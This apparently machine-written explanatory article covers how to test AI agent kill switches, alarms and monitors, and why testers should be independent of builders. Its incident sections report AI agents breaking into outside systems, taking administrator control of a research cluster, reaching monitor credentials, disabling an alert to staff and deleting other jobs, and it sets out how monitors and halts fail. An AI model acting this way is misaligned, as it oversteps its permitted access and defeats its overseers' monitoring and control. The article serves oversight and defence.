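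Panels also make the opposite error, showing stopped work as still running. In *CLI*, a thread on Cursor's forum, interrupted tasks still showed as running, and the panel's stop key didn't work on some tasks. A reply says users noticed this more with GPT-5.6 Sol because it starts more sub-agents in parallel, so a change of model can expose an old fault. A user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reports in *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes* that finished tasks still showed as running and left behind processes that had to be ended by hand. This happened with three models from two companies, so the fault probably lay in the tool. If a panel often shows finished work as running, staff will learn to ignore it, even when the work really is still running.

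A better panel would show separately whether staff have sent the stop order, whether the machine has confirmed that it halted, and whether an outside check has verified the halt. It would turn green only after the outside check. The tester can check the panel by deliberately leaving one agent running, and the panel fails if it still turns green.

### A halt that stops too much

All the faults above leave something running, but a halt can also fail by stopping things that should have kept running. The largest example so far is the US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026.

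Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1pm three days later and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw them (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The company didn't comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says a formal order followed at 5:21pm. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

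Anthropic could shut off access by model, but it couldn't reliably verify users' nationality in real time. Because the order took effect at once, the narrowest halt that satisfied it was to cut off every user of two models. Anthropic did this and kept its other models available. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the result "a global kill switch".

Willison lost access four hours and 38 minutes after the formal order. That interval includes any time spent on legal advice, argument and deciding what to do, so it doesn't measure how fast Anthropic can switch off a model. A drill log should record both when the order arrived and when somebody decided to halt, so that a reader can separate the time spent deciding from the time the shutdown took.

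The wider halt made the models unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026), whose *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* argues for more proportionate measures. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says the shutdown hurt people who were using the models to defend against cyberattacks. The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the danger justified any halt. The government was worried about a way round Fable 5's safeguards, while Anthropic said the method had exposed only minor flaws that other models could also find. Whichever of them was right, the halt was too broad, because it affected millions of people whom the order didn't cover.

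Rozenshtein points out that export controls on a model could bar some of the researchers the company needs to fix it. A company's own halt can cause the same problem on a smaller scale if it revokes the accounts of the engineers who investigate the fault. A drill should check that those engineers can still read the logs and reach the stopped machines.

The shutdown also suggests that withdrawing a model may not stop an agent that uses it. According to The Executive Brief's *US export order shuts off Anthropic Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a news summary, sessions in progress ended in errors and new requests went to older models such as Opus 4.8. Willison's script received an error that recommended Opus 4.8. An agent whose harness automatically follows such a recommendation would keep working with a different model. That would be harmless under an order about one model's abilities, but not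 if a company had withdrawn the model to stop the agent. Testers should withdraw the model from a few agents and see whether they continue.

A halt can single out certain users or agents only by information the system holds when the order comes. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls that establish their users' nationality. Such checks would intrude on millions of people to prepare for a rare order, so not every company should adopt them. Labeling agents is much less burdensome. The refund company can label each agent with its task, software version and server, and record who started it. It can then try a halt on each label, for example by stopping only the agents that run Tuesday's update, and check which agents stop and which continue.

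### Cutting the electricity

Colgan and colleagues list six responses to an out-of-control AI, in order of escalation: monitoring, voluntary disconnection, withdrawing the model, shutting down the data centre, forcing network companies to disconnect it, and cutting the electricity. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the costliest and least precise. They consider a case in which a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware but its developer cannot stop it, and conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut its power quickly.

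The first difficulty is finding the agent. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a rogue agent could be at any of many smaller, less visible sites. Officials might have to find the building before they could cut off its supply.

Finding and cutting the grid connection may also fail to shut a data centre down. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost the grid. When a power line failed outside Washington, data centres drawing 3.1 gigawatts switched to backup in about 30 seconds, according to ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*. The US government sometimes relies on this ability, as when it told East Coast data centres in July to use their backup generators and free electricity for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup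 generators during heatwave*). Some new sites may have no grid connection to cut. T&D World's *Report Examines Impact of AI Growth on U.S. Power Network* says developers are increasingly turning to their own generation, mostly from natural gas.

The law also adds delay. If a company won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) notes that a court order might take so long that the agent could copy itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

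Controls on electricity may still be worth keeping as a last layer. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they fail for partly different reasons from software controls, so they might still work when software controls have failed. The post limits its argument to AI that depends on large, visible sites, and a data centre of several hundred megawatts can't be moved overnight. The argument is weaker for the smaller sites that Colgan and colleagues have in mind.

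These legal obstacles apply when the authorities have to force a shutdown. A data centre operator who wants to stop a machine can turn it off. The refund company probably rents its servers, so it should find out whether its provider will do this on request, how long it takes at night and whose other work would stop too. It can then test the arrangement on one server. The test must cut both mains and backup power. When the power returns, the tester should check what starts automatically, because many servers restart their programs as soon as they boot.

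### A drill log for the refund fleet

Suppose the refund company holds its unannounced drill. As planned, four faulty agents pay dummy customers from the $5,000 test account. The halt ends the agents' sessions and revokes their credentials. One column of the log records what the on-call staff see on their panel, and another records the evidence from outside.

| Time | Halt panel | Ledger and outside checks |
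|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 200 agents running | First planted refund |
| 02:04 | Alarm | Refunds leave the test account at $160 a minute |
| 02:06 | No change | One faulty agent starts a sub-agent on another server, which adds $40 a minute |
| 02:09 | Manager orders the halt | The tester's probe obtains a new token that lasts an hour |
| 02:10 | Green: 200 of 200 stopped | Planted refunds continue at $40 a minute; all 50 delivery agents are working |
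| 02:12 | Green; staff record a success | No change |
| 02:26 | Green | The deadline for the last refund passes; the tester tells staff that the ledger is still moving |
| 02:34 | Green | Staff find the sub-agent and end it; refunds stop |
| 03:09 | Green | The payment service refuses the probe's token for the first time |
| 06:00 | Green | A morning schedule starts 20 new refund agents |
| 06:02 | Green | The ledger shows new refunds and alerts the tester, who calls the staff |
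| 06:09 | Green | Staff set the schedule to zero and end the 20 agents |
| 09:30 | Manager approves a restart | Five agents start on new credentials, with sub-agents disabled |
| 12:09 next day | 200 agents running | Thirty hours have passed without any use of the old credentials |

By 02:12 the staff had halted the main fleet without disturbing the delivery agents. It took them ten minutes, one minute under the limit.

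The panel missed the sub-agent because it counted only the sessions on its own list, and the sub-agent was never on it. By 02:34 the four planted agents had paid out 4 × $40 × 10 = $1,600 and the sub-agent 28 × $40 = $1,120. The total of $2,720 stayed within the test account, but the last refund came eight minutes too late.

The token failure was harder to see. The company had assumed that the payment service would reject revoked credentials within 15 minutes, but the service ignored the revocation and accepted the probe's token until it expired at 03:09. If the tester had used a token issued at 01:20, it would have expired at 02:20, which would have looked in the log like a successful revocation ten minutes after the halt. The sub-agent's token also kept working because the service ignored the revocation. If nobody had found the sub-agent, it could have continued making payments until its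 token expired at 03:06.

The third failure appeared nearly four hours after the panel turned green. The morning schedule started 20 new agents, each with a new identity, so revoking the old credentials did not stop them. They ran healthy software and paid only refunds that customers were owed. Some picked up refunds that the halt had interrupted, and the payment service rejected seven duplicates because their reference numbers matched refunds it had already paid. In a real runaway, the schedule might have started 20 faulty agents. At $800 a minute, they would have paid out $7,200 in the nine minutes before staff stopped them.

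The company must make three repairs before it repeats the drill. The harness must refuse to start any sub-agent that does not join the panel's list at startup. The payment provider must check each request against the revoked credentials or issue tokens that last only a few minutes. The halt must set every schedule to zero. The count of clean trials then restarts from zero, and the next drill should again run past 06:00.

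## Testing the alarm and the people who decide

Even a halt command that works in a second is useless until someone sends it. In the refund company's drill, monitoring raised the alarm after four minutes and the manager ordered the halt five minutes later. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11–13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not begin stopping the evaluation they came from until 19 July, although its staff had seen warning signs in May and June.

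### What OpenAI knew before it stopped the agents

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and some forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response still don't grasp the significance of the messages in early July |
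| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace the activity to the hacking test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service | They take the service offline and rebuild it; hacking tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI notices the break-in at Hugging Face | The test continues |
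| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether it affects OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool raises an alert at 12:03 UTC | Staff begin stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Staff link the agents to the break-in | They tell Hugging Face and block the test from running again |

The June alarm worked, going off two weeks before the break-in, and the people on call correctly traced it to a hacking test. Suspicious activity is normal in such a test, and they apparently took that as a reason to let it run. The response to the May sighting failed in another way, because the team that saw the problem was not the team that could act on it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that people at OpenAI knew in late May that models were reaching the open internet.

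In Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its own announcement, published the same day, OpenAI wrote "should have" instead of "could have".

On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stops. In that time the agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster and reached credentials belonging to the monitoring tool, so a slow decision can put the alarm at risk too. By 23 July staff had reported that all work on that family of models had been shut down, but they later found another version in use and stopped it on 29 July.

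### Would the new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI claims in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitoring uses AI to examine a model's written reasoning and its actions. OpenAI already had such monitors before July but did not run them on the evaluations involved in the incident.

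The claim is plausible, but it comes from a test on an incident whose details OpenAI already knew. During the investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitor better at recognising this type of behaviour. A monitor adjusted this way will do well on the same incident but may do worse on the next. The announcement also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because a monitor that flagged every session would have caught the agents too.

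OpenAI presents the claim as its own finding and cites no outside check of it. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the incident, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the June alert and the response on 19 July. Their report concentrates on how the agents worked together. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped to validate its key findings, but doesn't say whether this claim was one of them.

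A later incident is better evidence, because OpenAI could not have adjusted the monitor to fit it. On 20 September an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this after about 15 minutes, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian report of OpenAI's account. But when the company looked further, it found similar cases whose severity the monitor had underrated.

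A company can run a fairer version of OpenAI's test by keeping a copy of its monitor from before an incident and running that copy on the incident's logs. It should also run the copy on an ordinary week's work and count the false alarms that would have woken somebody.

### Pausing unless staff can rule out harm

Even a perfect monitor would have changed little if the people it paged had made the same decisions as in June, so OpenAI has changed the rule they follow. Previously, an on-call engineer who was unsure could leave a test running. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false.

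The 30 minutes start only when somebody receives the page. OpenAI has a separate goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something, so an hour could pass before a pause even if everyone meets both targets. The refund company's faulty fleet would pay out $480,000 in that hour. The company's own deadline for the same decision is six minutes. Other companies can copy OpenAI's rule, but they need to set the time limit based on their own losses.

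They also need to define a false alarm. The staff on call in June might have met the deadline easily by closing the alert as explained, because they knew which test had caused it. A stricter rule would require them to show that the agents had permission for their actions. An engineer at the refund company would have to match the unusual payments to an approved change in refund policy, not just identify the agents that made them.

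The September incident came less than four weeks after OpenAI announced its rule. A human reviewer began work three minutes after the monitor detected the problem, but the run ended only after about two and a half hours. It is unclear from Mediafax's report whether the alert was severe enough for the 30-minute limit to apply. Either staff missed the limit by well over an hour, or a real escape was rated too low for the rule to cover it. OpenAI revised its intervention procedures in response.

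OpenAI also found that it had misread some alerts. When an agent failed to get information from an outside service, the company sometimes assumed that the agent had never reached the service. A drill can test for that mistake by including an agent that leaves its permitted systems but retrieves nothing.

### Weeks without an alarm

Sometimes no alarm goes off, so nobody has to decide whether to stop the agent. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It opened public files and some private ones. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. The authorities said the agent had not accessed any individual's personal data.

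A halt could not have helped by August, since the agent's work had presumably ended weeks earlier. The delay still matters to a tester because it shows how long similar behaviour could have continued without anyone stopping it. Besides the stopping time, the company needs to record how long it takes to discover the behaviour and how long it then takes to warn the people affected, which in this case was another 30 days.

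Monitors can miss an incident because they never examine the session in which it occurs. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the report, lists the share of Anthropic's internal traffic that its monitors examined. One monitor checked 25% of the important actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools. A more limited monitor, which read the models' replies but not the requests, covered all of some other agent traffic.

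A monitor that samples 0.2% of whole sessions has a 1 in 500 chance of examining a particular harmful one. If it samples 0.2% of actions instead, it has a 45% chance of examining at least one action from a 300-action session (1 − 0.998³⁰⁰), but that action may look innocent. The share of harmful sessions a monitor catches is the share it examines multiplied by the share of those it recognises as harmful. A monitor that examines a quarter of the harmful sessions and recognises 90% of those catches 22.5%.

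In one case rud.is describes, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither the agent nor the sub-agents it started were monitored. One sub-agent deleted many other jobs, which is how staff found out. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi doubts Anthropic's assurance that it would notice serious misbehaviour, because the company did not discover its models' break-ins at outside organisations until it searched old transcripts in July. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents.

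### Planting faults for the monitor to find

A tester can measure detection by planting harmful sessions among ordinary ones and counting how many the monitor flags. The tester should plant several kinds of fault, repeat each kind, and report the results for each separately.

Suppose the refund company plants 20 kinds of fault ten times each, and the monitor flags 100 of the 200 sessions, for an overall score of 50%. That score could mean that the monitor catches every kind half the time, in which case an agent that repeats its fault three times has an 87.5% chance of setting off the alarm, if the attempts are independent. It could also mean that the monitor catches ten kinds every time and the other ten never, so an agent with one of the missed faults could continue for months. Ten trials per kind are also too few to show that the monitor never catches a fault, since one it misses all ten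 times could still have up to about a 26% chance of detection.

The tester should also state exactly which part of the monitoring the test covered. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic amended it to clarify that a test attack on its training monitors had covered one key component, not the full system. An outside tester may find weaknesses that the builders overlook. METR (2026) reports that one of its employees spent three weeks probing Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new ones.

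Planted sessions should go through the whole alarm chain and end with a message on somebody's phone, because a monitor alerts no one if it detects a fault but only writes it to a log nobody reads.

### A hundred false alarms a day

The easiest way to catch more harmful sessions is to make the monitor more sensitive, but then it will also flag more harmless ones. Suppose the refund company's 200 agents each handle 500 customer requests a day, so the monitor checks 100,000 sessions a day, one of which is harmful. If the monitor always catches the harmful session and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others, it will still raise about 100 false alarms a day.

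A 0.1% false alarm rate across 99,999 harmless cases a day produces about 100 false alarms. At 30 minutes each, staff need 50 hours a day to investigate them, and only one alarm in 101 is real.

Two people on duty around the clock can clear four alarms an hour, or 96 a day. Since 101 arrive, the queue grows by five a day. After a month the queue holds 150 alarms, and a new one waits more than 37 hours before anyone opens it. The monitor would still score 100% in a test that measured only detection. A third person on duty would stop the queue from growing, but real alarms tend to arrive in clusters, so even three would sometimes fall behind.

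For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to 1 in 100,000. By the sample-size rule for trials without a failure, a company needs about 300,000 ordinary sessions with no false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. The refund company handles that many sessions in three days, so it can check a vendor's figure on its own traffic before buying.

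A second monitor can also review the first one's alarms. Suppose it dismisses 95 of the 100 false alarms but also one real alarm in ten. Staff then spend about three hours a day on investigations instead of 50, and about 15% of the alarms they see are real. But the company misses a harmful session every ten days on average. Anthropic uses a second stage like this, which leaves about 50 cases a week for people to review, according to rud.is. A test has to cover both stages, because the second monitor may dismiss a planted fault that the first one caught.

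The reviewers need testing too. A reviewer who has dismissed 100 false alarms since yesterday will be inclined to dismiss the next one. The company can add planted sessions to the ordinary queue, without telling the reviewers which sessions are planted, and record how many the reviewers wrongly clear. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays of real bags.

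### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In August 2012, a faulty trading system cost Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, described the failure in an order the following year.

Knight had missed one of its eight servers when it installed new software. Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Nobody had designed the emails as alarms, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began at 9:30, the missed server started sending a flood of orders that no customer had asked for.

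Staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made those servers send unwanted orders too. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had made about four million trades while handling 212 customer orders. The regulator found that the firm had no procedures to guide its staff through an incident like this.

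The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. Halting all 212 orders at 9:31 would have annoyed some customers, but it would have given staff time to look for the cause without losing money. Knight's software was not an AI agent, and its faulty code did not resist being stopped. Staff still failed because they tried to repair the system before halting it, as engineers under pressure at any company might. A drill should record whether staff halt the system first, and should count any change made before the halt as a failure.

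### Automatic stops and stops that need approval

An automatic stop would remove the delay in deciding, which took longer than the halt itself in most of these cases. OpenAI says its end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. In November 2026 it announced Control Room, a system that checks whether each job still has permission to run before a model produces any more output for it. A monitoring model can order a stop directly, according to The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

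According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, OpenAI says a job becomes unable to progress within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving an order. That figure doesn't include the time people take to decide on the order. If most of the two and a half hours in September went on deciding, a 35-second halt would hardly have shortened them. The link from the monitor to the stop could make a larger difference, but only in cases that the monitor rates correctly.

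The argument for human approval is based on false alarms. If the refund company halted its whole fleet at each of the 100 daily false alarms, at $4,000 per halt, it would lose $400,000 a day, and staff would soon bypass the switch. Anyone who learned how to trigger the monitor could also shut the business down at will.

But the cost depends heavily on how much each alarm stops. Suppose the company automatically halts only the flagged session and passes the customer to a clerk, at a cost of $2 each time. A hundred false alarms a day then cost $200. If the harmful session would otherwise pay out $40 a minute for the 30 minutes it takes someone to investigate, the automatic halt saves $1,200. The company should automate that stop and keep a person in charge of halting the fleet.

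For the fleet, the company can add a timer. When total refunds rise above a set limit, the on-call engineer has six minutes to clear the alarm, and the fleet halts if nobody does. If the engineer is asleep or has no phone signal, the worst result is a false stop. Suppose this alarm goes off wrongly 20 times a year and staff clear 16 in time. The other four become false stops, which is within the company's limit of six. OpenAI is working on a similar timer that would end an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond within a short time.

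Timers and automatic stops suit an agent that handles refunds because customers can wait for their money. They are less suitable for an agent whose abrupt halt could injure someone, such as one that controls machinery. A company running such an agent needs either a safe state that the automatic stop can put it into without human help, or enough people on duty to decide quickly at any hour.

An automatic stop can also fail because its control service goes down. According to The Insider, Control Room blocks all requests to the models when this happens. That's sensible for research on dangerous models, since an agent that disabled the service would only stop itself. But every outage then becomes a false stop for everything that depends on the service, so a company has to count outages as false stops.

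### Drilling the people

Staff drills should be unannounced and held when people are least ready to use the switch, such as at three in the morning, on a public holiday or during a shift change. Each person on the rota should face at least one drill a year, because a team's best engineer may be the only one who knows where the halt console is.

Some drills should take place without the manager who usually makes the decision. The tester can secretly ask the manager not to answer the phone, then watch what the others do. They may not know who the deputy is, or the deputy may doubt that they have the authority to halt 200 agents.

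The tester should time every handover, because the total alone doesn't show what to repair. A drill at the refund company might produce this log:

| Step | Time since the alarm | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| The page reaches the engineer's phone | 0:20 | 0:20 |
| The engineer acknowledges it | 1:30 | 1:10 |
| The engineer checks the ledger and sees wrongful refunds | 3:00 | 1:30 |
| The engineer tries to phone the manager and gives up | 5:00 | 2:00 |
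| The engineer finds the deputy's number and gets an answer | 7:30 | 2:30 |
| The deputy orders the halt | 8:30 | 1:00 |

The decision took two and a half minutes longer than the six-minute limit, and in a real runaway that extra time would cost $20,000. Faster paging could save at most 20 seconds. The engineer knew after three minutes that the refunds were wrong and spent the next four and a half looking for someone with the authority to halt the fleet. If the company lets the on-call engineer do that alone, the same staff could meet the limit with time to spare. The company would also have to promise not to punish an engineer for a reasonable false stop, or many engineers would phone the manager anyway.

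Some drills should use alarms with harmless causes. If every drill ends in a halt, staff will learn to halt at every alarm, and the company will mistake this for good judgement. The tester might plant a surge in refunds that has a legitimate cause, such as a product recall, and see whether the engineer finds the recall notice before the timer runs out. Other drills should copy the June alert at OpenAI by pairing a real fault with an innocent-sounding explanation. The tester could have a colleague call to say the unusual payments are "just the new version", and record whether the engineer asks for proof.

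Another drill can begin outside the on-call team, as the May warning did. The tester shows a strange transcript to someone in customer service or research and measures how long the news takes to reach a person who can order a halt. If it never does, the company needs a phone number that any employee can call.

The alarm may also be off. In October 2026 an OpenAI agent disabled an automatic alert to staff, according to The Geek's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI дважды отключили системы контроля в октябре*, a Russian report that cites the Financial Times. When no alerts arrive, staff can't tell whether nothing has happened or the alarm is broken. The company can send a routine test alert every hour and have a separate system page someone if it doesn't arrive. The tester should then switch the alarm off without warning and time how long it takes anyone to notice.

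## Why the tester should not be the builder

The tester in the refund company's drill watched the payment ledger instead of the halt panel, used a token issued just before the halt, and kept watching past six in the morning. Each choice exposed a fault. An engineer who had built the panel would have expected it to count every agent, and so would have had little reason to do any of this.

Four arguments support having someone other than the builder test the kill switch. They require different kinds of separation between tester and builder, so a company that hires an outside firm may address only one of them.

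### Builders test what they already believe

An engineer who thinks every agent appears on the session list will write a halt that stops each agent on the list, and then a test that checks whether the list is empty. The test will pass no matter how many sub-agents are missing from the list. Running it 299 times won't reveal the problem, because every run relies on the same mistaken assumption.

A second tester helps by catching faults that the builder misses. Suppose the builder's tests find 80% of the faults in a switch, and the second tester, who knows the system less well, finds only 50%. If they find faults independently of each other, both will miss only 10% of the faults. But if the second tester only reruns the builder's scenarios, both may miss the full 20%.

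The tester can work for the same company as the builder. A colleague from another team may question a session list that an outside firm accepts. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran some of Anthropic's hacking tests, both believed the models had no internet access. The tester should therefore write down what the agents can reach before reading the builder's account.

### Builders lose by a failure

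A failed test can delay a release or lose a vendor a sale, which can distort the results even if nobody lies. Suppose a switch fails one time in ten and the company wants 20 clean trials in a row. If every failure counts, the switch has a 12% chance of passing. If the company's engineer finds an excuse for half the failures, such as a slow network, and repeats those trials, the chance rises to about 34%.

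The company also has a good reason to test honestly, because it loses if the switch fails in a real emergency. The refund company, for example, would bear its own losses from a runaway fleet. That reason is weaker when the harm falls on strangers, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It is also weaker for the individual engineer, who has a deadline this month and may have left before the next runaway. The case for an independent tester is therefore strongest for switches that protect people outside the company, and that tester's pay and career should not depend on the switch passing.

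### Companies can narrow the scope or soften the wording

A company can get a favorable report from an honest tester by limiting what the tester examines. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood Research covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in the Hugging Face attack. It left out whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the break-in went, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were adequate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). METR and Redwood's findings therefore can't show whether OpenAI could have stopped the agents sooner.

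Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued in Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in the same way. The comparison fairly describes what is missing. But METR and Redwood had no power to insist on more, so the likely alternative was no outside investigation at all.

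Wording can mislead even when every number is true. According to Axios, Anthropic says its monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour. Anthropic also says that, of 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring missed 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. If these figures describe the same test, the monitoring caught between 23% and 47% of individual attempts, and the 50% is the share of attacks it caught at least once. Anthropic published the breakdown itself, but a less candid company could have reported only the 50%.

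The remedy is a written agreement, made before the test, that lets the tester set the scope. The company can correct factual errors but can't edit the conclusions.

### Other people need evidence they can trust

A careful company and a careless one can each give a customer a report that its kill switch passed all ten drills, and the customer can't tell from the report which company was careful. The careful company therefore has its own reason to want an independent test, because without one the customer has no more reason to trust its report than a careless competitor's.

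This argument holds even if builders test perfectly, but only when somebody else, such as a customer, an insurer or a regulator, relies on the result. They need to know who chose and paid the tester. A trial of pollution auditors in India shows how much difference that can make.

### The Gujarat trial

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required its more polluting factories to undergo a yearly audit. For the factories in the experiment, a private firm visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the regulator. The factory normally chooses and pays the firm, and the experiment changed this arrangement.

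The old system already had safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors presumably didn't take all the readings they reported.

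The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeats were called back-checks.
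- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the study, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants still under the old rules, which showed how inaccurate the ordinary audits were. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59%. Auditors reported 73% of readings in a narrow band just under the limit, while the back-checks found 19% there.

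Across all pollutants, 56% of back-check readings were within the limits, but auditors reported that almost 85% were. If auditors rarely reported a reading as over the limit when it was within it, about one in three of the passes they reported was false. The new rules cut false passes by about 80%, which by the same arithmetic left about one pass in 12 false.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported more violations at the plants where they had fixed pay and back-checks, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors joining the scheme.

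The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through cleaner waste water. The worst polluters made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the regulator's penalties. Plants at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or had their electricity cut off in over 70% of cases, against less than 10% for plants just above the limit. The size of the fall is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

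### How far the trial carries over to AI

The Gujarat trial compared auditors whom the plants had hired with auditors whom someone else had assigned, paid and checked. All of them came from outside the factory, so the trial didn't compare builders with outsiders. A company that hires its own kill-switch tester is in the same position as the plants under the old rules, because it can pick the firm most likely to give it a passing result.

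Nobody knows which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that this change helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately. A company that adopts only the fixed fee can't expect the same result as in Gujarat.

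Back-checks are also harder to do on agents. Two people with the same instruments can measure the same chimney ten days apart and expect similar readings, but a fleet of agents may have received new software in that time. A second tester can repeat a halt command within the hour, but a repeated surprise drill is less of a surprise to staff who have just had one. Back-checks therefore suit the technical parts of a kill switch better than the human ones.

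Assigning testers at random requires a pool to draw from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the trial's first year, but few organisations have examined the internal safeguards of a leading AI company. An accurate report may also change nothing if failing a kill-switch test has no consequences. Plants in Gujarat did face penalties, and about one in ten had its utilities cut off at least once in the year before the trial.

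The 80% figure is unlikely to carry over, because Gujarat's auditors were doing such poor work that there was a lot to improve. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other sectors, and that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over time. The direction of the effect is more likely to hold. The researchers believe the conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits, and in 2013 they knew of no market where anyone other than the audited party hired the auditor.

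### Degrees of independence

Few companies can arrange everything that Gujarat tried, but they can choose among several degrees of independence.

| Tester | What improves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Another engineer | Fewer of the builder's blind spots | The same manager and the same deadline |
| Another department | Less pressure from the project's manager | The company still loses by a failure |
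| An outside firm that the company pays | No shared employer | The company picks the firm and decides whether to rehire it |
| A body that somebody else chooses and pays | No client to lose | It may still need the company's permission to see anything |

The safety standard IEC 61508 requires the people who assess whether a system is safe enough to be more independent when the risk is higher. At safety integrity level 1, an independent person is sufficient. Level 2 requires an independent person or department, level 3 an independent department or outside organisation, and level 4 an outside organisation. Where the standard offers a choice, the stricter option suits designs that are new or complex, or companies with little experience of them. AI agents meet all of these conditions, so a company that claims level 2 for its kill switch should have at least a separate department assess it.

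The refund company's target is a switch that fails in fewer than one emergency in ten. That is level 1, so a colleague who didn't work on the switch could assess it. But even at level 4, the standard allows a company to hire the organisation that assesses its switch, so it doesn't solve the problem found in the Gujarat trial.

NASA deals with that problem inside a single organisation. In 1993, in response to recommendations made after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, it set up a programme in West Virginia to independently check the software of its most critical missions. The programme's technical staff did not develop the software, and they form their own view of what could go wrong. Its managers decide what to examine and how, without needing approval from the project being checked. Its money comes from a budget that the project doesn't control.

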